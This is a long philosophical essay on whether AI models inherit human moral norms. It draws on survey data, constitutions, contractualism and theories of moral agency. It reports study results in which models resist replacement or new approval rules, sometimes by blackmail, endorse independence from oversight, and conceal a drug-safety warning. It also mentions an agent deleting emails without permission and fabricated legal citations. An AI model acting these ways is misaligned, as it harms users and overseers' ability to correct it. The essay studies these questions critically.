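In every culture, people's conduct differs from their ideals. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that learns norms from sentences and records how common an act is separately from whether people may do it. "People often cheat" affects the first record, and "you should not cheat" affects the second. The system was an older kind of AI that stored its knowledge as explicit symbols. Pretraining doesn't give a language model these separate records, so the model has to work out from context whether a passage expresses what people do or what they should do.

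Writing is also a lopsided record of what people do. A broken promise makes a better story than a loan repaid on time, so a model may underestimate how well people behave. Writing shows people's ideals more clearly than their behavior, through their complaints and excuses.

But an agent at work sees what people do as well as their ideals. Suppose a company's guide tells programmers to write a test for every change, but the project's history shows that they skip the test about half the time. An agent that imitates its human colleagues will sometimes skip it too. People are also influenced by what others do. Olson and Forbus cite an experiment in which people littered more where there was already litter.

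Post-training is likely to teach models what people approve of more than what people do, at least where raters reward what they approve of. The Cosmos Institute's comparison fits this explanation, since post-trained models were worse at predicting people's moves in repeated games. But the result would also fit if post-training had made the models cooperate whatever the other player did, which few people hold as an ideal.

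### What people want from an AI

People don't all approve of the same things, however. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when an earlier survey asked them how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23%, and usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

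People who asked for truth wanted different things. Some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted to hear every side so that they could decide for themselves. A few wanted facts that people dislike hearing, or an end to political correctness. A system that gave the expert consensus on vaccines, for example, could satisfy the first group but seem dishonest to the last.

People disagreed on other points. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were for it and 33% against. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Some also wanted things that are hard to combine with honesty. One respondent, who accepted that AI has no feelings, wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way."

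These percentages count what respondents mentioned in about 40 words, so the 78% who didn't mention politeness may still want it. The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who independently coded a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. Still, no one asked for an AI that forgives, returns favours or respects itself, although people admire all of these in one another. People may hold some ideals for humans that they don't hold for machines.

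Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object to the usual way of training on such preferences, in which developers fit a single reward function to raters' choices between two answers. Kilov and colleagues used the same formula to turn judges' choices into scores.

Suppose that, for some request, 60% of raters always prefer a refusal and 40% always prefer a full answer. The best-fitting gap in reward between the two responses is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the refusal six times in ten, so the two cases can't be told apart from the reward. If training pushes the model hard towards the higher reward, the model will refuse almost everyone, including the 40% who wanted an answer.

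### How consistent people can add up to an inconsistent morality

Taking the majority view on each question can produce a morality that nobody holds. Suppose Ben told his neighbour Ruth, "I'll try to drive you to the airport on Sunday," and then had to work a night shift on Saturday. Ruth's relatives agree that Ben must drive her if he promised to and doing so would cause no serious harm, and that otherwise he need not, but they disagree about the facts.

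| | Ben made a promise | Keeping it does no serious harm | So he must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brother | Yes | No | No |
| Aunt | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The brother thinks Ben will be too tired to drive safely, and the aunt thinks "I'll try" is not a promise. Each relative is consistent, but the majority holds that Ben made a promise, that keeping it would do no serious harm, and that he need not keep it. Together, these three views break the rule that all three relatives accept. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma.

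We could resolve the inconsistency in several ways. We could accept the majority's two premises and conclude that Ben must drive, although two of the three relatives think he need not. We could instead accept the majority's conclusion and say nothing about the reasons, but then we could not tell Ben why he is free to stay in bed. Or we could adopt all of the mother's views and ignore the other relatives. Each method gives a consistent answer, but we can't determine from the relatives' votes which one to use.

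Pretraining does not force a model into this position, because the model can use the aunt's views to predict what she writes next and keep them apart from the brother's. The danger comes when developers want one assistant with one set of answers. If different raters judge separate conversations about promises, harm and duties, training could reward the majority answer in each without checking that the answers are consistent with each other. This might explain some of the unstable verdicts that models give, though a confused model would give them too.

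### Letting someone choose

One remedy is for a person or a company to write down a single set of principles, as Anthropic did for its Claude models. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, the principles in its early method drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on the work of AI laboratories. Under one principle, the model was to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience", which treats most of humanity as a single audience.

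In 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, writing that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent." Anthropic drew much of the document from ideals that people already hold, such as honesty and care for others. It asks Claude to be more honest than most people expect one another to be, avoiding even the white lies that many consider polite. It also adds requirements with no close human model. During the present period of AI development, Anthropic wants Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems, even above Claude's own wider ethical judgement. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction.

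Anthropic has used human ideals to write one for a new kind of agent, so a system trained on such a document may inherit human ideals only in part. The ban on white lies is a strict version of an old ideal, and some religious communities have lived by something like it. Accepting correction also has partial precedents. A civil servant carries out policies she voted against, and a junior surgeon hands over the scalpel when a senior one asks for it. But neither lets an employer rewrite her values overnight, and we would think less of someone who did.

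A defender could answer that people have always made ideals this way. The founder of a monastic order takes most of the rule from ordinary morality, makes some parts stricter and adds duties that outsiders don't have, and the monks' ideals are still human. That seems right about the ideals' content, but monks choose to enter the order and can leave, while a model's training begins before it could agree to anything. The comparison therefore gives less support to the claim that the ideals are the model's own.

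The constitution also relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Models tend to acquire related dispositions together, so whoever writes a phrase such as "wise and virtuous agent" does not control every disposition the model acquires from it.

### Human virtues in a system built to serve

Models may pick up unwelcome traits along with the norms they learn. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) describes models trained on three constitutions. The "virtuous" and "subordinate" constitutions draw on the same parts of Aristotle as Del Pinal's work on ethical personas. In this study, under the virtuous constitution, the assistant is to weigh every instruction instead of simply obeying, respect itself, and treat excellent reasoning as its ultimate good. Under the third, "generic" constitution, it is to be helpful and harmless.

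The researchers then tested whether the models would endorse 779 statements in 13 categories. A typical statement expresses a wish for as much power and influence as possible. They counted an answer as risky if the same attitude in a far more capable system would make it harder for people to stay in control. These are some of the percentages of risky answers from the models based on Mistral-7B, after the largest amount of training on ordinary safety examples.

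| | Virtuous | Generic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from oversight | 50.0 | 28.3 | 3.3 |
| Powerful positions | 40.0 | 21.7 | 6.7 |
| Refusal to defer to authorities | 38.3 | 28.3 | 5.0 |
| Wish to be more creative | 85.0 | 88.3 | 43.3 |
| All 13 categories | 48.8 | 44.2 | 21.8 |

The subordinate model clearly gave the fewest risky answers. The evidence that the virtuous model is riskier than the generic one is weaker. Del Pinal and colleagues call the overall difference between the two significant, but their appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 at this stage of training, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The overall score also counts a wish to be more creative alongside a wish to escape oversight, though few people would worry about the first. And the virtuous constitution still left the model less risky than it had been before any of this training, when it had learned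 only to be helpful and 64.7% of its answers were risky.

A further experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained the generic model further on one of the constitutions, using statements about power and oversight as well as ordinary safety examples. Training on the virtuous constitution raised the share of risky answers, training on the subordinate one lowered it, and more training on the generic one made no significant difference.

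Del Pinal and colleagues also tested the conduct of larger models. Some played an office assistant that learns from its inbox that the company plans, for instance, to replace it or to require approval for its actions. The virtuous models acted against such decisions more often than the subordinate ones. But this measure includes both blackmail and polite requests to reconsider, which a good employee might well make.

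The subordinate models were more willing to help users with harmful requests and to carry out an employer's dangerous or unlawful orders. This is hardly surprising, since an agent that lets others set its goals has little basis for refusing when those goals are bad.

Training on virtue did not guarantee ethical behavior either. In one sample response, a model trained this way worked for a drug company whose chief medical officer had warned that a new medicine might seriously harm about 3% of patients. The model noted that it faced an ethical dilemma, but it reasoned, "My role is to execute the plan," then released the shipment and left the warning out of the launch materials.

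These experiments test one reading of Aristotle, in which helping people is good mainly because it exercises the assistant's own excellence. A constitution built around the virtues of a good nurse or trustee might give quite different results. The civil servant also falls between the two constitutions, since she serves governments she dislikes but will not falsify figures for them. Anthropic's constitution is meant to produce a similar combination.

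Independence is a virtue in people partly because an independent person has one life to protect and limited power, and other people can resist her. In a system far more powerful than anyone who might correct it, the same trait would leave people relying on its good judgement. Del Pinal and colleagues allow that such a system might use its judgement kindly, but people would no longer have the final say. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out some of the ideals people hold for themselves, and the more selectively they choose, the less the system's norms are simply inherited from people.

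### Seeking agreement instead of a shared morality

Contractualists would rather not settle whose ideals are right. On their view, an AI should do what the people affected would agree to under fair conditions. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, measure how good an arrangement $x$ is for $N$ people by multiplying their gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x),$$

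where $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much better off person $i$ is than with no agreement. Suppose one plan gives two neighbours gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first has the larger total, 10 against 8, but the second has the larger product, 16 against 9. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that leave nobody with almost nothing.

This avoids the difficulty in Ruth's family, because her relatives don't have to agree on whether Ben made a promise. They might all accept that he should pay for a taxi, her mother because he owes Ruth a lift, her brother because it keeps a tired man off the road, and her aunt because it would be neighbourly.

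Working out what everyone would accept takes time and information, so Levine and colleagues propose shortcuts. An agent can follow an existing rule in familiar cases and simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. It should choose the method with the greatest expected benefit after accounting for the time and information each requires. They think people already cope with differing values in roughly this way. For instance, someone who understands why a road has a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" will let a doctor through in her own car.

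They tried this on four language models, with 240 cases of the kind an AI agent might meet. In one, an agent needs a protected file from a research collaborator it cannot reach. In half the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to follow rules often got these cases wrong. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly all the cases right but wrote the longest answers, and models told to choose between the methods fell in between.

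The researchers set the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist standard, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory when asked, not that the theory is right. Letting an agent imagine consent is also dangerous. An assistant that deletes an inbox because it is sure the owner would agree has broken a rule for what looks like everyone's benefit. Levine and colleagues would have agents consult real people when enough is at stake, but an agent has to recognise those cases before it acts.

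This scheme still requires moral choices. Someone must choose the formula's baseline, and a person whose alternative to an agreement is miserable will gain from almost any deal, including a poor one. Someone must also decide who takes part and whether animals or future people count. Contractualism is itself one moral theory among several, as Levine and colleagues recognise when they invite people with other ideals to adapt their method. But it does give the inheritance argument another form, in which a system might take on people's ways of reaching agreement rather than any one group's ideals.

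### Growing up among conflicting norms

Defenders of the inheritance argument can also reply that people learn morality from sources that conflict. A girl might learn from her grandmother that family comes first and from her teachers that she should follow her own ambitions. She might also hear adults praise honesty and then watch them lie about her age to get a cheaper ticket. Nobody would say that she therefore has no obligations as an adult.

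Conflicting data alone does not rule out moral obligation, since humans also learn their norms from people who disagree and still have obligations.

The reply is less successful at showing that a model is in the girl's position. She will probably have worked out what she owes her grandmother by the time she is thirty, and other people can then hold her to it. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, the apparent values of some models shifted with the tone of a question. A person whose apparent values shifted this way would have trouble saying what she stood for. A model can also answer thousands of people at once, and may side with the grandmother in one conversation and with the teachers in another.

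Some of that variation is harmless. A traveller who takes her shoes off in a Japanese home and keeps them on in an American one shows the same respect for her hosts in both, and a model could treat many cultural differences this way. But it can't do that when a user asks whether she owes it to her family to give up her job. Her family and her friends may sincerely give her opposite moral advice, and a model that recommends either answer takes a side.

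## Philosophical analysis: whether reproducing a norm makes a system bound by it

Suppose the model tells this user that she does owe it to her family to give up her job. If that is correct, she has an obligation, but it doesn't follow that the model has one. Similarly, when a witness swears to tell the truth and a court interpreter repeats "I swear to tell the truth" in another language, the oath binds only the witness. The interpreter has a duty to translate accurately because she is a person who accepted the job, and that duty doesn't depend on which words she repeats.

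The inheritance argument therefore needs some further fact about the system, besides its having learned a norm, that makes the norm binding on it.

### Judging a thing by the standards of what it imitates

The most promising candidate is the system's function. Aristotle held that what a thing characteristically does sets the standard for a good one, so a good shoemaker is one who makes good shoes. *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025), a paper on the foundations of ethics, explains how he extended this to people. Their characteristic activity is living by reason, so a good person is one who does this excellently. A defender of the inheritance argument could extend it again, to systems that emulate people:

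1. If people make something to be like an F, the standards of a good F apply to it.
2. Developers make language models to be like humans.
3. Human ideals, such as honesty, are among the standards of a good human.
4. If a standard applies to a thing because of what it is, the thing has an obligation to meet that standard.

Therefore, language models have an obligation to be honest.

The first premise is false as it stands, because the standard for an imitation is accuracy. A wooden decoy can be a good imitation of a duck without laying eggs, and a portrait of a swindler is good if it looks like him. By the same standard, a model that continues a swindler's letter does well if it writes a convincing fraud.

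A narrower premise, that we can judge a thing by the standards of the work it does, avoids this problem. We judge an artificial heart by the standards of a good heart because it does a heart's work. An email agent does an assistant's work, so we can likewise judge it by the standards of a good assistant, which include waiting for approval. But this premise justifies only the standards that the job requires. A good assistant has to be honest and discreet, but doesn't have to be a loyal friend or a patient parent.

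The fourth premise is the weakest. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse compares moral judgements of people to a gardener's judgements of plants, but a gardener who calls a rose defective because it fails to flower doesn't mean that it has neglected a duty. Similarly, a portrait of an honest man has no duty to be honest, and an artificial heart that stops hasn't wronged the patient. The standards for roses and artificial hearts do give people reasons to act, such as the gardener's reason to prune and the surgeon's reason to choose a different device. The standards of a good assistant likewise give reasons to the people who build and run an email agent, but we can't infer that the agent has those reasons itself.

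Even for people, the claim that a standard gives them a reason to meet it needs an argument. *Agency as Normative Kind* sets out to answer the philosopher Paul Katsafanas, who grants for the sake of argument that humans have a function, then asks, "Why should I care whether I am a defective instance of my kind?"

### Whether agency brings its own norms

Constitutivists, including Katsafanas himself, try to close this gap by deriving norms from what it is to act at all. On his definition, an activity $A$ constitutively aims at a goal $G$ if every instance of $A$ aims at $G$ and aiming at $G$ is part of what makes something an instance of $A$. Whatever aims at $G$ then has $G$ as a standard of success. *Agency as Normative Kind* uses chess as an example. Someone who moves the pieces with no intention of ever giving checkmate isn't really playing, and a player does better or worse depending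 on how well her moves lead to checkmate.

If action itself has such an aim, its standard applies to everyone who acts. Christine Korsgaard says this aim is self-constitution, roughly making oneself into a unified agent, and argues that acting on moral principles is part of this. David Enoch objected in 2006 that a sceptic could accept all of it and still ask why she should be an agent. She could say she was happy to be a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim of self-constitution.

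The best reply to a sceptic who proposes not to be an agent is that she can't do what she proposes. As Korsgaard points out, a person who resolves to stand still and do nothing has chosen to stand still. People can faint or fall asleep, but setting out to become unconscious is an action. And anyone who seriously asks "Why should I be an agent?" is weighing reasons, which is what agents do.

But an aim isn't shown to be worth pursuing by the fact that someone can't give it up. A compulsive gambler may be unable to stop pursuing the next win. A constitutivist can answer that the gambler is able to step back from his craving and ask whether to act on it, whereas nobody can step back from agency and still ask anything. That seems right, but it establishes little about morality, because a careful thief also deliberates, chooses and acts.

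*Agency as Normative Kind* gives an Aristotelian argument from agency to morality: all agents aim to flourish, flourishing requires the virtues, and so all agents aim to cultivate virtue. The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise about what agents know and accept, because a patient can want to be well without wanting the operation she needs. It is also unclear what flourishing would be for a language model, and virtues such as courage and temperance suit creatures that can be hurt and get hungry.

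Enoch invented the shmagent as a problem for a theory, but a language model may actually be one. The reply to Enoch works only against someone who is already an agent. A model can output "Why should I be an agent?" because philosophers have written such sentences, so the output doesn't show that anyone is weighing reasons. Korsgaard also counts a movement as an action only if it expresses the person as a whole, not some force at work in her. It is hard to say what the whole would be for a language model. In the router example, the router switches between two honest personas so that the system misleads its users, and neither persona seems to be the one who acts.

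Constitutivism also gives human training data a smaller role than the inheritance argument does. If moral norms follow from agency, they bind any agent, including one never trained on human data. Learning from people might help a system know its obligations, but would not be why it has them. So whether a system has obligations depends on whether it is the right kind of agent, and philosophers disagree about what that requires.

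### Taking on a commitment

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments, and that one of the two requirements for taking on commitments is intrinsic intentionality. A mental state has intentionality if it is about something. The thought that there is a dog in the yard is about a dog, and whoever has the thought is mistaken if the yard is empty. Keshet calls this kind of aboutness intrinsic. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so Keshet calls its aboutness derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken.

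The other requirement is self-attributed action, which means taking one's actions as one's own, so that one can later stand by them or disown them. A person who lies on purpose can take the lie as their own, but someone who breaks a vase during an epileptic seizure can't treat the breakage as expressing any commitment. Keshet's last premise is that systems built on the transformer, the network design behind most language models, lack both intrinsic intentionality and self-attributed action. He concludes that they are not responsible for what they do.

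The argument applies most directly to obligations that people take on deliberately, such as promises. But the duty not to injure strangers requires no commitment and binds even people who reject it. Commitment therefore can't be the source of every obligation, although an agent might still need to be capable of commitment to have any obligations.

The title refers to how a model produces text. It gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the scores become probabilities:

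$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting the operator can choose. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Suppose an email agent is about to write either "ask" or "delete", with scores of 2 and 1. It asks in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. Raising the temperature makes the agent delete emails more often, but nobody would say that it gives the agent more choice. Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make a system the author of its output.

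A choice may still happen before the random draw that selects each token. The tokens' scores come from a long calculation on the text in the context window, which may include the owner's instruction to wait. If that calculation responds to the instruction as a reason, the random draw doesn't rule out a choice, just as noise in a person's neurons doesn't rule one out. The operator can also remove the random draw by setting the software to always take the highest-scoring token.

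The weakest premise is therefore the claim about what transformers lack. Keshet supports it by noting that training rewards models for matching statistical patterns, not for grasping meaning or truth. He adds that a system trained only on text relates words to other words, not to things. He accepts that models which also process images or sound are somewhat different, but cites research in which text still dominates their output.

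But what training rewards doesn't determine everything the trained system can do. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, yet it produced people who can have true thoughts about dogs. Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of pretraining but not of reinforcement learning, where the model samples its own attempts and developers reinforce the successful ones. An agent that deletes a file and then gets an error when it tries to open it has at least some connection between the word "deleted" and the state of the disk.

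Keshet's case about self-attribution is stronger. He describes a model that asserts in one context that people ought to keep promises, later justifies breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two. Someone committed to the first answer would treat the conflict as her own problem. Keshet doesn't test whether models can do this, which is an empirical question.

Keshet also replies to functionalists that producing the same outputs as a person doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But Sekatskaya, for one, doesn't count matching outputs as enough either.

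### Boundaries that a system cannot trade away

A recording may contain the same words as a witness's testimony, but only the witness has a duty to be truthful. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that optimisation itself is the obstacle to a system being governed by norms. On Sarma's account, norms can govern a system only if it has two capacities. The first, Incommensurability, is the capacity to treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere could justify crossing them. The second, Apophatic Responsiveness, is the capacity to stop when about to cross such a boundary without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile, much as a hand jerks back from a hot stove.

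Sarma's argument has three premises:

1. A system can respond to norms only if it has both capacities.
2. A system that always maximises a single number has neither, because every value becomes a weight in the total and the system always takes the highest-scoring option.
3. Maximising such a number determines everything that a language model does, once developers have trained it on human feedback.

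It follows that no such model can respond to norms, however large or capable it is.

In Sarma's illustration, accuracy adds 100 points to the reward, and the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. We can write this reward as

$$R = 100a + s,$$

where $a$ is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and $s$ is the user's satisfaction. If $s$ always lies between 0 and 10, an accurate answer scores at least 100 and an inaccurate one at most 10, so the system never makes the trade. Uncertainty brings the problem back, however. A system that is 95% sure of a claim expects to lose 5 points by asserting it instead of admitting doubt, and it will assert it if confidence pleases the user by 6 points more. But people also accept small risks of wronging others, for example whenever they drive, and we don't usually think that this violates a norm.

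The first premise may also be too strong. A consistent utilitarian thinks a large enough benefit could justify any act. She has no absolute boundaries in Sarma's sense, but she can keep a promise because she sees a moral reason to keep it.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Developers use the reward to adjust the model's parameters during training. When the finished model answers a question, it calculates probabilities for the next token, not the reward. Sarma considers the objection that humans are also products of optimisation, and replies that evolution selected for fitness but produced mechanisms that work by their own logic, without tracking fitness. The same could be true of a trained network. The reward shaped its mechanisms, but researchers would have to examine them to learn what they respond to.

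Sarma offers as evidence the ways models fail, such as flattering users, giving reasons that did not produce their conclusions, and carrying on when they have no evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, after it had assured them that the cases were real. People do these things too, but Sarma treats a person's failure as a lapse in a capacity the person has, and a model's failure as a sign that it lacks that capacity. This assumes the difference that the argument is supposed to prove. Sarma also holds that outside observers can establish that the capacity is absent but never that it is present, so no amount of good conduct would count decisively in a model's favour.

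### Whether obligation requires feeling

Sarma deliberately leaves aside whether machines feel anything, but many philosophers think it matters. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) describes a standard view on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and recognise what morality requires. On this view, both abilities depend on consciousness.

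Carissa Véliz defended a requirement of this kind in 2021, when she called algorithms "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a person does but has no experiences. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, quotes and answers her argument, which comes to this:

1. A moral agent must be responsive to moral reasons, which involves feeling their pull.
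2. Nobody can feel that pull without some experience of pleasure and pain, though nobody needs to have felt every kind of pain.
3. Algorithms have no experiences.

Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

The first premise is questionable because "feeling the pull" of a reason could mean that the reason changes what someone does, or that she has a certain experience when it does. Responsiveness clearly requires the change in conduct, but it doesn't obviously require the experience. A surgeon at the end of a long shift may feel nothing for her patient and still stop because the patient has withdrawn consent. Véliz could answer that the surgeon understands why consent matters only because she has been hurt before. No human case can refute this answer, because every surgeon has felt something at some point.

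Semler argues that a being could have all the main capacities for moral agency without consciousness, by which she means experience that feels like something. She considers four of these capacities, beginning with action. Acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions, and people have many of these without any accompanying feeling. For example, someone can pack her passport because she believes Switzerland is a country, even though holding that belief doesn't feel like anything.

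Semler thinks a being can have moral concepts without the related experiences, just as a blind person can have the concept of red without ever having seen it. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people try to avoid it, that it affects how they act, and that causing it needlessly is wrong.

The third capacity, responsiveness to moral reasons, has three parts. Suppose taking the quickest way home would injure a bystander. A responsive agent notices this, counts it as a reason against that route, and takes another. It would also have decided differently if the morally relevant facts had been different.

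Moral understanding involves grasping why something is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and applying the explanation to new cases. Semler points out that people can do this for experiences they have never had. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but we can still understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

Semler concludes that if a being can take moral requirements as reasons for action, it is subject to them, because it makes sense to expect it to meet them. This deals with the problem that defeated the argument from function. Unlike a rose, which can't take the gardener's standard as a reason to flower, a system with these four capacities could take honesty as a reason not to mislead someone.

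The weakest part of Semler's argument is the step from particular feelings to feeling in general. Her human examples are people who lack some experience but have many others, and Véliz requires only that an agent has felt something. Semler concedes that nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, and that her claim is speculative to that extent. She also asks why a zombie that harmed someone, knew it was wrong and offered compensation would not be responsible. But here she assumes that the zombie can know right from wrong without experience, which Véliz denies. Semler gives her opponents good reason to explain why experience matters, but she acknowledges that this does not prove her claim.

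Semler doesn't claim that current AI systems have these capacities, and some evidence suggests that they don't. She thinks an agent without consciousness could be moved by a desire for others to be well off. But Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no better for causes they preferred, which casts doubt on whether the models' stated preferences motivate them as desires would.

Formosa and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that a bacterium has a basic agency that language models lack, because it constantly adjusts its behaviour to stay alive, while models pursue only objectives that others have set for them. They also describe models as unable to adapt to new contexts. That description fits a simple chatbot better than an agent that runs a command, gets an error message and tries something else.

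They compare current systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because the values of both come from outside, and say that the systems can't critically revise those values. The comparison supports their conclusion that the systems lack full autonomy, but it is weaker evidence about whether the systems have duties. People who grew up under oppression still have obligations, even if they are less to blame for some of their failures to meet them.

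### Applying a principle without being subject to it

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that they can still follow Kant's ethics. For Kant, a maxim is the principle on which someone acts, such as "When I need money, I will make a promise that I don't intend to keep." His formula of universal law permits people to act only on maxims that they could also will everyone to follow. The maxim about false promises fails this test because if everyone made such promises, nobody would believe them.

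A Kantian moral agent also gives the moral law to herself through her own reason and acts out of respect for it. Sanwoolu thinks a machine can't do this, because its principles come from its programming and data. But she points out that a child may tell the truth only because her parents do, and the act is still good. Developers could therefore build systems that are morally constrained without treating them as morally accountable.

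Her proposal assumes that something which isn't a moral agent can apply a moral principle, and that the universal-law test is formal enough for a machine to run. It also assumes that transformers have a functional equivalent of practical judgement, the ability to see which facts matter in a particular case. The test can't work without that ability. For example, if someone has promised Toby $5,000 under duress, a person with good judgement sees that the duress matters and revises the maxim "I ought always to keep promises" before testing it.

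Sanwoolu's support for this last assumption is weak. She observes that a transformer can use context to distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". But working out the sense of a word is very different from recognising that a threat can make a promise invalid. Lazar's tests with distracting detail are better evidence, though they examine models' analysis rather than their conduct.

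Sanwoolu also asked Google's Gemini about a man who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer stated his maxim as using the oven even though it wastes energy, and rejected it. When she asked for alternatives, Gemini produced a maxim of using the oven "this one time" while working towards something more sustainable, and rated it more likely to pass. This illustrates an old problem with Kant's test, that the result depends on how someone words the maxim. In the same way, an email agent applying the test might approve the maxim "I will delete emails without asking when the inbox is very full and its owner is busy." Sanwoolu acknowledges that the test is hard to apply consistently.

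Sanwoolu argues that a system can apply a moral principle correctly without being subject to it. If so, correct application is not enough to show that the system has obligations. Her argument that machines can't be Kantian agents is less convincing. She says that a system with Kantian laws built into it would be compelled to follow them, but developers don't have that much control over language models, which often break rules they were trained to follow. A child raised by Quakers may also come to endorse the principles she was taught through her own reason, so the external origin of a system's principles doesn't prove that it can't do the same.

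### What a future system could satisfy

The table lists what each position would require of a future system and whether an outside observer could tell that the system met the requirement.

| Position | What the system would need | Whether outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutivism | Conduct that expresses the system as a whole, with an aim it can't give up | Perhaps, by tracing what produces its conduct |
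| Keshet | States that mean something to the system, and commitments that it takes as its own | They could test for consistent commitments, but he gives no test for meaning |
| Sarma | A mechanism outside optimisation that stops the system at a boundary | They could find it absent, but never confirm its presence |
| Véliz | Some experience of pleasure and pain | There is no agreed test |
| Semler | Action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding | Largely, through behaviour and internal workings |
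| Kant, as Sanwoolu reads him | A will that gives itself the moral law | Sanwoolu thinks that AI systems can't have one |

Most of these positions allow that some future machine could be bound by norms. Keshet limits his argument to systems that learn by predicting the next token and generate output by sampling, and he allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis. Sarma considers whether anyone could build the right kind of mechanism an open engineering question. A separate filter that blocks forbidden outputs would not qualify, because it would control the system from outside. Formosa and colleagues don't rule out future moral agents without consciousness, and suggest that these might combine several approaches to ethical decisions.

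Semler's conditions are the easiest to approach gradually. Human training data helps with some of them because it contains moral concepts, examples of people weighing reasons, and explanations of why acts are wrong. This supports a better version of the inheritance argument than the argument from function did. Human text could help a system acquire the capacity to recognise moral reasons and act on them, and the system would have obligations because of that capacity, not because it resembled people who have obligations.

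Researchers could test part of this capacity directly. Semler gives the example of an agent that has to divide money between two people and would decide differently if one had stolen from the other. An experimenter could put an AI agent in charge of a small budget, place evidence of the theft among hundreds of routine messages, and see whether the payments change. In other runs, the messages could instead contain an irrelevant fact, such as where one person went to school. The experimenter would also have to examine the model's internal activity to rule out that it was merely reacting to the word "stolen".

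A system that passed every such test but felt nothing would meet Semler's criteria for moral agency but not Véliz's. Philosophers have traditionally assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. But if only conscious beings can be wronged, as Formosa and colleagues believe, this system would be an agent but not a patient. It could owe Summer Yue an apology for deleting her emails, even though she could not wrong it.

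## Philosophical analysis: what responsibility requires beyond imitation

Yue's agent could have owed her an apology without deserving blame for the deletions. People sometimes break obligations through no fault of their own, as the nurse with the mislabelled vial may have done, and they still apologise. To decide whether someone deserves blame, we usually ask whether she knew what she was doing and was in control of it. A confession is poor evidence on either point. Innocent people have confessed to crimes, and a language model can produce a fluent confession regardless of what caused its earlier output.

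### Recognising reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) gives an influential account of control that doesn't require the agent to have been able to do something else. Suppose a neuroscientist has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote Green if he starts to lean any other way. Jones thinks it over and votes Green for his own reasons, so the chip never operates. He couldn't have voted differently, yet he seems responsible for his vote. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process that actually produced the act, here Jones's ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would have responded to good reasons for doing otherwise.

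Responding to reasons involves both receptivity, which is recognising them, and reactivity, which is acting on those one recognises. An account of responsibility that demanded perfection in both would excuse almost everyone. Someone who knows she ought to finish a report but goes to the cinema has recognised a reason without acting on it, and we would blame her for that. But an account can also demand too little. An attacker who would have put down his knife only if his victim had been wearing a green hat responds to one possible reason, but so oddly that we would doubt whether he understands reasons at all.

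Fischer and Ravizza settle on a middle position, moderate reasons-responsiveness. The process that produces an action must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a regular, understandable pattern. But it only has to act on a good reason to do otherwise in one possible case, because they think a process that can act on one such reason could act on any.

The process must also be the agent's own. On this account, people make it their own by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for it. They must hold these views because of evidence, such as the effects of their choices, and not because someone implanted the views.

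### Ten versions of one deletion

Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to delete a folder of old patient records to free up storage, and it does. Researchers then write ten versions of the task, each with a good reason to refuse. In one, a court has ordered the clinic to keep the folder. In another, a doctor still needs the records to treat a patient. The agent names the reason in nine versions and refuses in four of those. It deletes the folder in the other five, and in the one where it missed the reason.

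| Form of the account | What it requires | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Recognising and acting on every sufficient reason | Fails, because it missed one reason and ignored five |
| Moderate | Recognising reasons in an understandable pattern, some of them moral, and acting on at least one | Passes, if its nine successes and one miss make sense together |
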